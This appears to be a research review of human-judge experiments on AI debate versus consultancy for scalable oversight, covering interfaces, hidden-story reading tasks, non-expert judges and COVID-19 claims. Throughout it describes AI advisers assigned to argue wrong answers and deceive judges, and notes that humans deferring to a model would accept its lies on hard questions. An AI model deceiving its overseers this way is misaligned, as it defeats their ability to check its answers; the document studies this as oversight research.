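| 90% (three chances in four) or 50% (one in four) | 0.12 | Yes |
| 90% or 70%, equally likely | 0.047 | Just short |
| 85% or 75%, equally likely | 0.01 | No |

In the first case, the judge may be about to hear a serious objection to the answer they favor. The expected score is −0.47 at 90% confidence and −1 at 50%, for a weighted average of −0.60. That improvement easily outweighs the penalty for continuing. In the last case, the judge expects to hear similar arguments again and should stop.

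Michael and colleagues set the charge for each round at 0.05 because a judge at 90% would benefit from another round even if it raised their confidence by only 2%. This is correct if the increase is certain, but a judge can't count on one. If a judge at 90% expects the next round to move them five points up or down with equal probability, the round is worth only about 0.02. So the charge may do more to discourage judges from continuing than the researchers intended.

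Judges tended to stop too soon. In 33% of the debates they got wrong, they stopped after one round or immediately after changing their preferred answer, so the debaters had no chance to respond to their reasoning. Michael and colleagues suspect that the effort of judging another round gave judges an additional reason to stop. They suggest requiring one more round in both situations, or increasing the reward for being right.

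### Screens with the story and a clock

Two earlier studies let judges see the story but gave them little time to read it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, recruited 194 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site. Judges could spend as long as they liked on the question and the two answers before pressing a start button, which revealed the full story, one written argument for each answer, and up to three quotations supporting each argument. Clicking a quotation scrolled the story to that passage and highlighted it. After 90 seconds everything disappeared, and judges had 30 more seconds to choose an answer.

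The judges saw immediately whether they were right. They earned $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for a correct answer, which came to about $16.40 an hour for someone who was right 65% of the time. Unlike the logarithmic score, this payment did not depend on confidence. Judges clicked the same button for the same bonus whether they were certain of an answer or barely leaning towards it.

About one question in ten was an attention check. When a check included quotations or arguments, the researchers paired the wrong answer with material from a different question, so a careful reader could rule that answer out. Judges who had seen at least five checks and got fewer than 60% right couldn't continue.

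Judges had 90 seconds for two arguments and a story of about 5,000 words. Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds with pilot judges and found almost no difference in accuracy, though several people in the pilots complained about an earlier 60-second limit. In the main experiment, half the judgements on screens with arguments took 57 seconds or less, so the time limit didn't cut most people off.

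Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges much more time. They first timed pilot judges who had no limit for reading the arguments, then allowed five minutes per judgement. Judges gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, each on a seven-point slider. The slider started in the middle, at "abstain", and had three levels of confidence on either side.

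The bonus depended on where the judge set the slider. At first, a fully confident judge gained $0.60 if they were right and lost $0.60 if they were wrong, while a judge who abstained earned $0.15. A judge who was 60% sure could expect 16 cents from leaning slightly towards their answer, 15 cents from abstaining and 12 cents from claiming full confidence. The differences were small, and judges were more confident than the researchers had expected. In a survey, several judges said they avoided abstaining because they didn't like to seem indecisive, or because they thought the task was to pick an answer.

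The researchers then changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid best for anyone less than 75% sure, and told the judges that knowing when to abstain was part of the task. Abstentions rose from 7–8% of judgements to 20–26%. Because the researchers made both changes at once, either could have caused the increase.

### Screens for debates between AI models

Khan and colleagues also hid the story from judges, but replaced the human debaters with AI models. Both models wrote simultaneously in every round. Every debate had three rounds, because a debater needs at least three to criticise the opponent's argument and then defend its own. Fixing the number also prevented judges from stopping too early, as they had in the New York University experiments.

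In the static version of debate, the judge reads a finished transcript and decides, while in the interactive version the judge can also comment between rounds. Consultancy has a static version too, in which another AI model questions the consultant and the human judge reads the transcript.

A program checks each quotation against the story and labels it verified if it matches and unverified if it doesn't. The instructions tell judges to trust only the verified ones. Judges give their verdict as a confidence between 5% and 95%, so they can't record complete certainty. On the New York University platform, where judges could enter 99%, they were overconfident above 90%. These different limits make it harder to compare calibration between the two studies.

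After initial training, Khan and colleagues stopped telling judges whether they were right, so that the judges wouldn't keep learning during the test. They also kept only 21 of 30 recruits, based on how well the recruits agreed with each other and explained their verdicts. Parrish and colleagues had instead kept the half of their pilot judges who performed best, which is a less realistic way to choose supervisors for questions whose answers nobody knows.

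In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o debated each claim over three rounds, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false. Both cited sources that the researchers had supplied, and the judge could question either one. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes. The 68 judges came from the recruitment site Prolific, and half held skeptical views about COVID-19.

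Before and after the debate, judges chose "true" or "false" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They also explained their final verdict in writing. Low confidence ratings describe how sure a judge feels and can't be read as probabilities. For example, a judge who chooses "true" with a confidence of 30 can't mean that the claim has a 30% chance of being true, because then they should have chosen "false".

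### The interfaces compared

"Varied" marks a feature that differed within a study. The other features listed stayed the same throughout.

| Study | Judge's part in the exchange | Length and timing | Quotations | Rating scale | Feedback and pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Reads only | One argument per side, up to 500 characters (varied: shown or hidden); 90 seconds (varied in pilots: 60, 90 or 120) | Up to three per side, linked to the story (varied: shown or hidden) | Choice of answer | Immediate feedback; $0.15 plus $0.40 if correct |
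| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Reads only | Argument and counter-argument (varied: shown or hidden); five minutes per judgement | Linked to the story | Seven-point slider with "abstain" in the middle | Bonus shown after each question (varied: reward for abstaining) |
| Michael and colleagues | Comments every round and decides when to stop | 750 characters per turn; no time limit | Up to 250 characters per turn, in yellow and listed in story order | Credence every round | Correct answer shown at the end; hourly pay and a leaderboard |
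| Khan and colleagues | Varied: reads only, or comments between rounds | Three rounds of up to 150 words per debater (varied in an earlier trial: 80–110 or 300–350) | Labelled verified or unverified | Confidence from 5% to 95% | No feedback after training |
| Rahman and colleagues | Can question either debater | Three rounds; about 11 minutes | Citations to supplied sources | True or false, with confidence from 0 to 100, before and after | |
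| Carro and colleagues | Reads the debate | Up to 100 words per turn | | Choice of answer before and after | |
| Liu and colleagues | Reads turns in a set sequence | Minimum wait on each turn | | | |

Michael, Khan, Rahman and their colleagues also varied whether the judge heard from two debaters or a single consultant. Most of the controlled evidence in these three studies comes from that comparison, which tests the protocol more than the interface. Few of the interface features in the table have been tested directly with human judges, some only in pilots or early trials.

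Comparing studies can't fill the gap, because they differ in several ways at once. Michael and colleagues found that debate helped judges, while two earlier studies by Parrish and colleagues found no benefit. Michael and colleagues point to three differences that might explain this: their debates could always go on for another round, and their judges could ask questions but couldn't look at the story. The last difference may matter most, since a judge who can skim the story has less reason to pay attention to the debaters, but none of these studies changed it while keeping the other two the same.

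## Does debate help judges who cannot read the source text?

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers ran four experiments in which people judged debates about QuALITY stories. Parrish and colleagues ran the first two and found no benefit from the arguments. Michael and colleagues, and then Khan and colleagues, found that judges were about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Samuel Bowman co-authored all four papers and the questions come from the same dataset, so the difference in results needs explaining.

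### Arguments written by freelancers

For the one-turn study, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for one of two answers to each question. Writers earned $0.10 for each judge who picked their answer when it was correct and $0.50 when it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The published collection covers 112 stories and has 2,944 arguments, half of them for correct answers.

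The judges all had 90 seconds with the story. On some questions they saw only the story, on others they also saw quotations the writers had picked for each side, and on the rest they saw the quotations and the arguments. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had fooled most hurried readers and that most people who had read the whole story had called the best decoy. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The order was the same on the remaining questions, so the quotations helped a little and adding the arguments gave no further benefit.

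A follow-up survey of 91 judges fits this. Those who said they read the quotations were more accurate than those who said they didn't, but reading the arguments made no difference. Twenty-one judges had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. This was sensible, since half of the arguments defended a wrong answer, but these judges could not benefit from the arguments they skipped.

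Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers had worked independently. The case for the right answer did not expose the faults in the case for the wrong one. In the two-turn study, the researchers therefore had writers attack the existing arguments.

For one question, judges had to identify an alien ship's main concern. The correct answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The argument for the wrong answer was that the masters were probably bounty hunters, since bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and it included a quote in which the ship explains that its masters want to examine the passengers. Debate is supposed to produce this sort of correction, but these judges also had the story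 on their screens, so they could have found much of this evidence themselves.

The 16 judges saw either the quotations alone or the quotations with the arguments. These are their verdicts after the second turn, under the original bonuses and under the later ones that encouraged judges to abstain when unsure:

| Bonuses | What accompanied the story | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, leaving out abstentions |
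|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Original | Quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Encouraging abstention | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Encouraging abstention | Quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

None of the differences in accuracy between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. The counter-arguments didn't help either. Under the original bonuses, the accuracy of judges with arguments fell slightly, from 72.8% after the first turn to 72.2% after the second. However, a study with 16 judges could easily miss a small benefit.

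Poor writing doesn't seem to be the explanation. Members of the research team read four of the stories and scored every argument about them out of ten for how close it came to the best case available. The averages were all above seven, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly addressed the argument they were attacking. Parrish and colleagues consider the type of question a more likely explanation. When a question has one plainly right answer, the writer defending the wrong one is at a real disadvantage. Other questions require interpretation, such as judging the mood of a story, so both answers can be defended and an honest debater has no decisive passage to quote.

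### Experienced debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge altogether and recruited people who were good at arguing. Their 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. They completed 413 sessions, split between debate and consultancy and between human and GPT-4 advisers:

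| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round (limit 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| Debate between GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

When the advisers were human, judges scored ten points higher with debate than with consultancy (p = 0.04, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the two protocols were equally good). Because the debaters doubted some of the official answers, Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%.

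The debates were also shorter and showed judges less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8% in consultancies. The advantage of debate therefore can't come from judges seeing more quoted text. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants have to quote heavily because judges have no other reason to believe them, whereas a debater's claim gains credibility when an informed opponent can't refute it.

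The whole gap comes from dishonest consultants, who deceived their judges 40% of the time. If about half of the consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right roughly 88% of the time with an honest one, slightly more often than with two debaters. An opposing debater protects judges from a dishonest consultant but may make them slightly less accurate when the consultant is honest.

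The pattern was different with GPT-4. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Apparently it lied so badly that judges could often tell, but when it was honest they were left with some doubt. It was also a poor debater and repeated itself. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared, compared with 3% for people. Judges also gave it lower ratings for its evidence and for how well it engaged with its opponent.

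These results come from a 2023 model that was bad at lying, so they are weak evidence of how later models would do. They do show that an opponent is of little use when the lone adviser can't deceive anyone. Michael and colleagues also argue that as advisers become more skilled, debate gets better and consultancy gets worse. The results do shift in that direction from GPT-4 to human advisers, but neither GPT-4 condition differed significantly from either human one.

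### How much weight the ten points can bear

The difference between 84% and 74% is barely statistically significant. A rough calculation from the number of sessions suggests the true gap is between zero and about 20 percentage points. A couple more wrong verdicts in the debates would have raised the p-value above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The sessions also weren't independent. Participants judged many debates each, several questions came from the same story, and some questions appeared more than once. Judges differed a lot in skill, and the best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged. When Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between judges in a statistical model, the gap remained significant, but barely (p = 0.0487).

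Timing is harder to correct for. Data collection began in February 2023, but the researchers only developed the consultancy protocol in June and added GPT-4 in July, and people joined and left during the study. By the time regular feedback sessions began, participants had plenty of experience with human debates but were still learning how to question a consultant. Some of the ten-point gap could therefore reflect greater practice with debate. Six of the 19 participants were also running the study, and judges inevitably knew whether they were hearing from one adviser or two.

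Another worry is that judges may have done well partly because the dishonest debaters missed winning strategies or gave up too easily. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is hard to check, because someone would have to invent a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it. The theoretical case for debate assumes that both sides play as well as possible, and nobody knows how close these debaters came to that.

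### AI debaters a few months later

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second copy of the model, which hadn't seen the story, chose the one most likely to persuade. Consultants used the same procedure. Twenty-one judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions in December 2023 and January 2024. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy.

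The gap was statistically significant both when judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could also comment between rounds (p = 0.048). Judges did worst with a consultant defending the wrong answer, as in the New York University study. They also differed most in that situation, so supervision that relies on a single adviser depends more on having a good judge.

Khan and colleagues had run seven smaller experiments over the previous weeks, changing the prompts, models and word limits as they went. Debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both. In one, they introduced equal word limits for the two protocols to check that debate hadn't been winning only because its transcripts were longer. Judges' accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in debates they only read.

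That range includes a trial that used GPT-4-32k without selecting among alternative arguments. Michael and colleagues had used the same model in New York, where accuracy was 78%. The prompts, judges and questions all differed, so it is unclear which of them changed the result, but the model's limits alone don't explain the earlier disappointing accuracy.

Unaided judges were right 60% of the time in a separate experiment with 24 questions and 480 verdicts, so the 28-point improvement compares different sets of questions. Accuracy varied much less than that between sets in the earlier trials, so the improvement is surely real. QuALITY's own annotators scored 89% on its hard questions when they could read the whole story. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried annotator had got right, so they expect that readers would score better than 89% on their selection.

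This evidence is firmer than the New York result because it includes far more verdicts and the protocol was settled before the final test. But all 953 verdicts concern the same 47 questions, so a few questions that GPT-4-Turbo argued unusually well or badly could shift the totals. The debaters were also models trained to be helpful and honest, and they often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues reduced these concessions by adjusting the prompts and choosing the most plausible wrong answers, but they leave open whether debate would work with a model that was really trying to deceive.

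### Why judges still chose the wrong answer

Both teams reviewed the wrong verdicts and labelled their causes. A verdict could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. A dash marks a cause that a study didn't list for that protocol.

| Cause | Debates, Michael and colleagues | Consultancies, Michael and colleagues | Debates, Khan and colleagues | Consultancies, Khan and colleagues |
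|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest side used its evidence poorly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 24% | 5% | 3% |
| Honest side didn't answer its opponent | 21% | 0% | 26% | – |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% | – | – |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% | – | 74% |

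The percentages from the New York study rest on few cases. Its accuracy figures imply about 25 wrong verdicts in each protocol, so the 46% is around 11 debates and the 25% about six. Khan and colleagues had more errors to analyse, with 161 wrong verdicts. All four researchers who did the labelling in the New York study had also debated and judged in it.

When judges failed in consultancy, it was usually because the consultant withheld information. A judge can ask whether any passage supports the other answer, but a dishonest consultant can say there is none, and an honest one would often say the same. Participants in the New York study advised judges to ask for evidence against the other answer instead.

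Honest debaters, who argued for the correct answer, could read the story but sometimes failed to use the evidence in it. Khan and colleagues often found that the honest debater had never quoted a passage that would have settled the question, and had sometimes repeated an old quotation instead. Human debaters occasionally weakened their own case by saying false things. Judges usually ruled against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to, and this hurt honest debaters whose misreadings of the story looked like lies. At least one honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

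Michael and colleagues find this encouraging. Better debaters should miss less evidence, making this kind of error rarer, while better consultants should become even harder to question. The argument about consultants is convincing, but the one about debate is less certain because a more skilled liar would also be harder to answer. They accept that only further experiments can show which effect is larger. Bowman was more cautious about further gains on these stories. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* he called 84% "good but not perfect" and noted that it had taken many months of intensive work, so there might be few easy improvements left.

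Obfuscated arguments were a problem in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, but not a significant one in the New York debates about stories. This is reassuring for reading comprehension but is only weak evidence about physics, because a dispute about a story usually comes down to a few passages that a debater can quote, and a debater who suspects an error can check the text.

### Why the results changed

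| Study | Who argued | Who judged | Judge's view of the story | What debate was compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Freelance writers | 194 crowdworkers | 90 seconds with the full text | The story alone, or with quotations |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Freelance writers | 16 selected freelancers | Up to five minutes per verdict | The story with quotations |
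| Michael and colleagues | Experienced debaters, or GPT-4 | The same group of people | Quotations only | Consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 21 selected annotators | Quotations only | Consultancy, or the question alone |

The last column matters most because the studies measured different things. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has quotations from both sides. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues asked whether two advisers are better than one who may be lying. The answer could be "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second without contradiction.

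A single explanation may cover all four studies. Judges may benefit from seeing evidence that both sides have selected, and the arguments around it may add little. In the one-turn study, quotations from both sides improved on the story alone. In the hidden-text studies, a dishonest consultant could leave out the damaging passages, and a second debater could supply them. The main evidence against this explanation is that judges in New York did better with debate while seeing less quoted text, which suggests that they were learning something from the exchange itself. But one well-chosen passage from an opposing debater could help judges more than several from a dishonest consultant. Settling the question would require showing human judges both sides' quotations from a hidden story without the arguments, a comparison that neither team ran with people.

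Two of the explanations that Michael and colleagues offer are unlimited rounds and questions from the judge, but later evidence shows that debate can help without either. They had argued that a debater who might always face another round has a reason not to lie. Khan and colleagues stopped every debate after three rounds, which let both sides make final claims that nobody could answer, and debate still beat consultancy. Their judges also did just as well without asking questions. Both features might still matter when debaters or judges are weaker.

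Adding a turn may not help much by itself either. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a study led by Samuel Arnesen, trained AI debaters on QuALITY questions and found that AI judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. That agrees with the two-turn result from Parrish and colleagues, though a person might make better use of a rebuttal than an AI judge does.

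Hiding the story remains a plausible cause. In their summary of the field, Carro and colleagues contrast the failures of short debates without full access to information with the success of debates about a hidden text. But hiding the story wasn't enough by itself. The GPT-4 debates in New York also had a hidden story, unlimited rounds and a judge who could ask questions, and they did no better than consultancy. The advisers' skill must also matter, if only because an opponent can't prevent deception that a consultant isn't capable of.

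The judges changed too, and those in New York also debated regularly. The questions differed somewhat because Michael and colleagues left out any that a reader could answer from one or two sentences, since a single quotation might have decided them. They warn against comparing their absolute accuracy figures with the earlier ones.

The hidden story, the better advisers and the different comparison could each have contributed to the change, and probably more than one did. No study changed just one of them. A direct test would show the same debates to similar groups of judges, one with the story and one without it, and give a third group only the quotations.

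In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael reviewed both positive studies and cautioned that his own result came from only one domain. He also mentioned that researchers at Google DeepMind, using AI judges, had not found the same benefit on questions that had no source text to hide from the judge.

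## Does debate help judges who lack expertise or already hold an opinion?

A person judging a debate about a hidden story could usually answer the question if they could read the story. They understand every sentence the debaters quote and can recognise a decisive passage. A judge who lacks the skill to interpret the evidence has a harder problem. Someone who can't read a medical scan can't use it to tell which of two diagnoses is right, and a line from a proof means little to someone who can't follow the proof.

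Kenton and colleagues expect future AI systems to differ from people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge all at once, an argument that Carro and colleagues take up. Hiding a text from judges imitates only a lack of information. It also tends to produce judges with no opinion, as in the New York University debates about stories, but people who supervise AI systems will often start with a view about the question or the system.

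A closer imitation, called sandwiching, needs three parties: a non-expert, an AI system that can do the task but may not be honest about it, and an expert whose answers show whether the non-expert is right. The aim is for the non-expert to reach the right answer and have good reason to be confident in it.

### Judges who can't program

A group at New York University tested debate with judges who had no programming experience. Each question showed a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and the judge had to say which output the function would produce. Judges heard either two debaters or a single consultant, and they had a search engine on the screen.

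One function counted the even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards) below 12. The correct output was four even and six odd. The debater defending the wrong output, ten even and two odd, claimed that even numbers were more likely to be palindromes, then retracted this in the next turn and admitted that its answer was implausible. Another function counted the sentences in a text that began with the word "I". It returned 0 for "Hello world". A consultant assigned to argue for 1 said that the function followed an abstract, metaphorical logic, but the judge didn't believe it.

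The adviser in this first pilot was GPT-4 Turbo. For the second, the researchers chose harder questions and switched to Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if the instructions hinted at deception, so they removed every hint. They also gave the dishonest adviser a doctored line-by-line record of the program's run to make its lies more concrete, but this made little difference. One adviser claimed that 14 is less than 5, which a judge can reject without knowing any programming.

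Honest advisers made mistakes too. One judge chose the right output because the consultant kept giving the same list of values whatever the judge asked, which the judge took as a sign that it was correct. Working through the function by hand shows that the list had infinity where there should have been a 4.

In each pilot, five judges completed ten debates and ten consultancies on the same four questions. The researchers then dropped the project in this form because judges did so well with a single consultant that there was little deception for an opponent to prevent, and harder questions only made both sides less competent. These results aren't evidence against debate, since a fair test needs a consultant that can fool a non-programmer, and these models couldn't. The pilots also don't show whether the search engine helped, because every judge had it and they visited less than one website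 per session on average.

### Unfamiliar science and technology

Carro and colleagues tested debate with judges who knew little about the topic. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten on each of ten developments that most people know little about, such as exascale computers, mirror-image molecules and 3D-printed organs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds. The debaters had no source text to quote, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up, so judges had to rely on the debaters' claims.

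Each topic also had a general question. For supersonic aircraft, it was whether anyone has built aircraft that can fly faster than sound. One specific question was about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. Someone who believes supersonic aircraft never existed will probably pick the false statement. Carro and colleagues used the general questions to get roughly equal numbers of judges with right and wrong beliefs.

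In the debate on this question, one side pointed out that Concorde entered passenger service in 1976 and that the ban kept it off profitable American routes. The other side argued that you can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

Each person took part in only one session, with these results:

| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer |
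|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, right general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 | 2 |
| Debate, wrong general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 | 2 |
| Consultancy, all judges | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Consultancy, right general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 10 | 11 |
| Consultancy, wrong general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 6 | 7 |

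The improvement with debate is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.028), but the slight decline with consultancy is not.

Judges in the debate group changed wrong answers more often than right ones. Of the 54 who started with the wrong answer, 35% switched, compared with 11% of the 38 who started with the right one. This difference matters because the group started below the 50% that guessing would produce. If these judges had guessed and been unlucky, guessing again would have brought them back towards 50% without any help from the debate, but it should have changed right and wrong answers at about the same rate. In consultancy, 41% of judges who started wrong switched, as did 44% of those who started right, so judges often changed their minds but were no more likely to do so when they were wrong.

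The final accuracy of 57.6% is less impressive. With 92 judges, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so they could have scored this by guessing. Most of the improvement came from judges whose general belief was wrong, but they were still wrong more often than right after the debate.

Carro and colleagues don't report a direct test of debate against consultancy with human judges, so the p-values here are rough calculations from the group sizes. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher with debate, but the difference was not significant (p ≈ 0.24). The change from initial to final accuracy was 18.8 points higher with debate. That difference was significant (p ≈ 0.03), but would not remain so after the kind of correction the researchers applied to their own tests. It also depends on the debate group's lower initial accuracy.

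The groups weren't perfectly matched either. About 49% of the debate judges started with the wrong general belief, compared with 40% of the consultancy judges. Consultancy judges could also ask questions, while debate judges only read a transcript, which should have favored consultancy if it had any effect. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that reading these debates moved judges toward the correct answers, but it doesn't establish that they ended up more accurate than judges who had talked to a consultant.

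A further 89 judges read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. After the debate about American policy, for example, they might be asked whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question before the debate. This accuracy is almost the same as the 57.6% in the main debate group, so Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related claims.

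That conclusion is premature. The 58.4% wasn't significantly above chance, and the true difference between the two groups could be as much as 13 to 15 points in either direction. The questions also differed before and after the debate, so some of the change could come from differences in difficulty. The topics make this sort of transfer easy, too. For example, a judge who accepts that Concorde carried passengers can answer the question about the crash without any new knowledge of aviation.

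The experiment by Carro and colleagues offers limited evidence about expertise. They acknowledge that their questions are hard because the facts are unfamiliar, not because they require long reasoning, and that no domain experts checked the statements. They also tested panels of people and AI judges, and debate helped the AI judges much less consistently.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

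Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19 as their topic because many people hold firm opinions about it, yet scientific papers can settle many specific claims. They took 121 claims from a dataset whose claims experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The GPT-4o debaters could cite web pages from a collection that deliberately included misinformation, so the side defending a falsehood also had sources. Judges couldn't consult the sources.

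The skeptics among the 68 judges believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The table gives both groups' accuracy before and after each kind of session:

| | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, skeptical judges | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Debate, all judges | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
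| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultancy, skeptical judges | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges were about ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy (p < 0.01). The gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptics. Rahman and colleagues report the p-value for the skeptics' gap as 0.2 in their text but below 0.01 in a figure caption. The number of sessions fits 0.2, so the skeptics' gap may be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' gaps wasn't significant either (p = 0.13).

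Mainstream judges did badly in consultancy because they were easier to mislead. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they gave in 60% of the time, compared with 39% for skeptics. When a consultant disagreed with a judge, the judge ended up adopting the consultant's answer in about 60% of sessions. This looks more like deference than the resistance that Rahman and colleagues suggest such disagreement often provoked.

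Mainstream judges did better with debate than with consultancy only because they abandoned fewer right answers. They abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, and corrected a wrong answer in about 15.5% of sessions under each protocol. This matches the hidden-text experiments, where an opponent was most useful against a dishonest consultant.

The experiment shows less clearly whether debate overcomes prejudice, because skeptics were only about three points less accurate than mainstream judges before hearing any arguments. Their general beliefs evidently didn't decide how they judged most of these claims. By contrast, the judges with wrong general beliefs in the study by Carro and colleagues started with accuracy far below 50%.

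Debate's accuracy advantage over consultancy was larger among judges who began with less confidence. Among those who began with a confidence below 40 out of 100, final accuracy was 76.7% with debate and 56.4% with consultancy. Among those who began at 70 or above, it was 70.7% with debate and 63.4% with consultancy. Debate did not prove especially good at correcting firm mistakes. Judges who were confident and wrong corrected themselves in 33% of debates and 42% of consultancies, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.29).

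Debate improved calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy, so after hearing a consultant they did worse than if they had always said 50%. Judges were overconfident under both protocols, most of all when they reported more than 80% confidence.

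The comparison has a serious weakness. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They were only 1.8 points more accurate before the arguments began, so they don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19. But careful people may learn more from an argument, which could explain some of the ten-point gap.

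In a second study, Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o play the part of their human judges, giving it a description of a participant's age, politics, education and views on COVID-19, among other things. These imitation judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters also had this description and 77.3% when they didn't. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a description was right 69.8% of the time. Every type of judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

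Rahman and colleagues see this as a sign that AI judges with human-like profiles could help supervise advanced systems. But the AI judges imitated particular people poorly. After a debate, an AI judge agreed with the person it was imitating 66% of the time, and two unrelated judges with the same accuracies would agree about 61% of the time because both are usually right. GPT-4o was both the judge and the writer of the arguments, so the judge was no weaker than the debaters.

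AI models were also the only judges of a separate set of 184 claims about climate change. Consultants raised accuracy when they were right and lowered it sharply when they were wrong, while debate gave steadier results. About four-fifths of the claims were true, so a judge who always answered "true" would have been right about 80% of the time. The results are some evidence that the pattern isn't limited to COVID-19, but they aren't evidence about human judges.

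### When the judge already trusts the AI

Judges can also have an opinion about the system they are supervising. If they know it is usually right, they may simply accept its answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confirmation Bias* that this habit can produce results that look like successful oversight.

In an earlier experiment led by Bowman, people answered difficult questions by chatting with a language model. They did better than either the model alone or people working alone, and seemed to have learned to question the model well. But a reanalysis found that on the part of the test covering general academic knowledge, longer conversations were associated with less accurate answers. People exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they were most accurate when they asked nothing.

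Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose a person knows a share $k$ of the answers and the model is right with probability $m$ on every question. Their combined accuracy is

$$k+(1-k)\,m.$$

If the person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, they would get 55% right alone. If they instead defer to a model that is right 65% of the time on the questions they don't know, they would get 79%. The pair is more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even though the person catches mistakes only on questions they could already answer. On questions too hard for the person, $k$ is zero and the pair does exactly as well as the model. If the model started lying on those questions, the person would accept every false answer.

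This explanation is plausible but unproven, because hard questions might lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern. The pattern also didn't appear when people answered questions about long stories that they had no time to read in full. Recchia and colleagues point out that answering from their own knowledge wouldn't have helped people much on that task.

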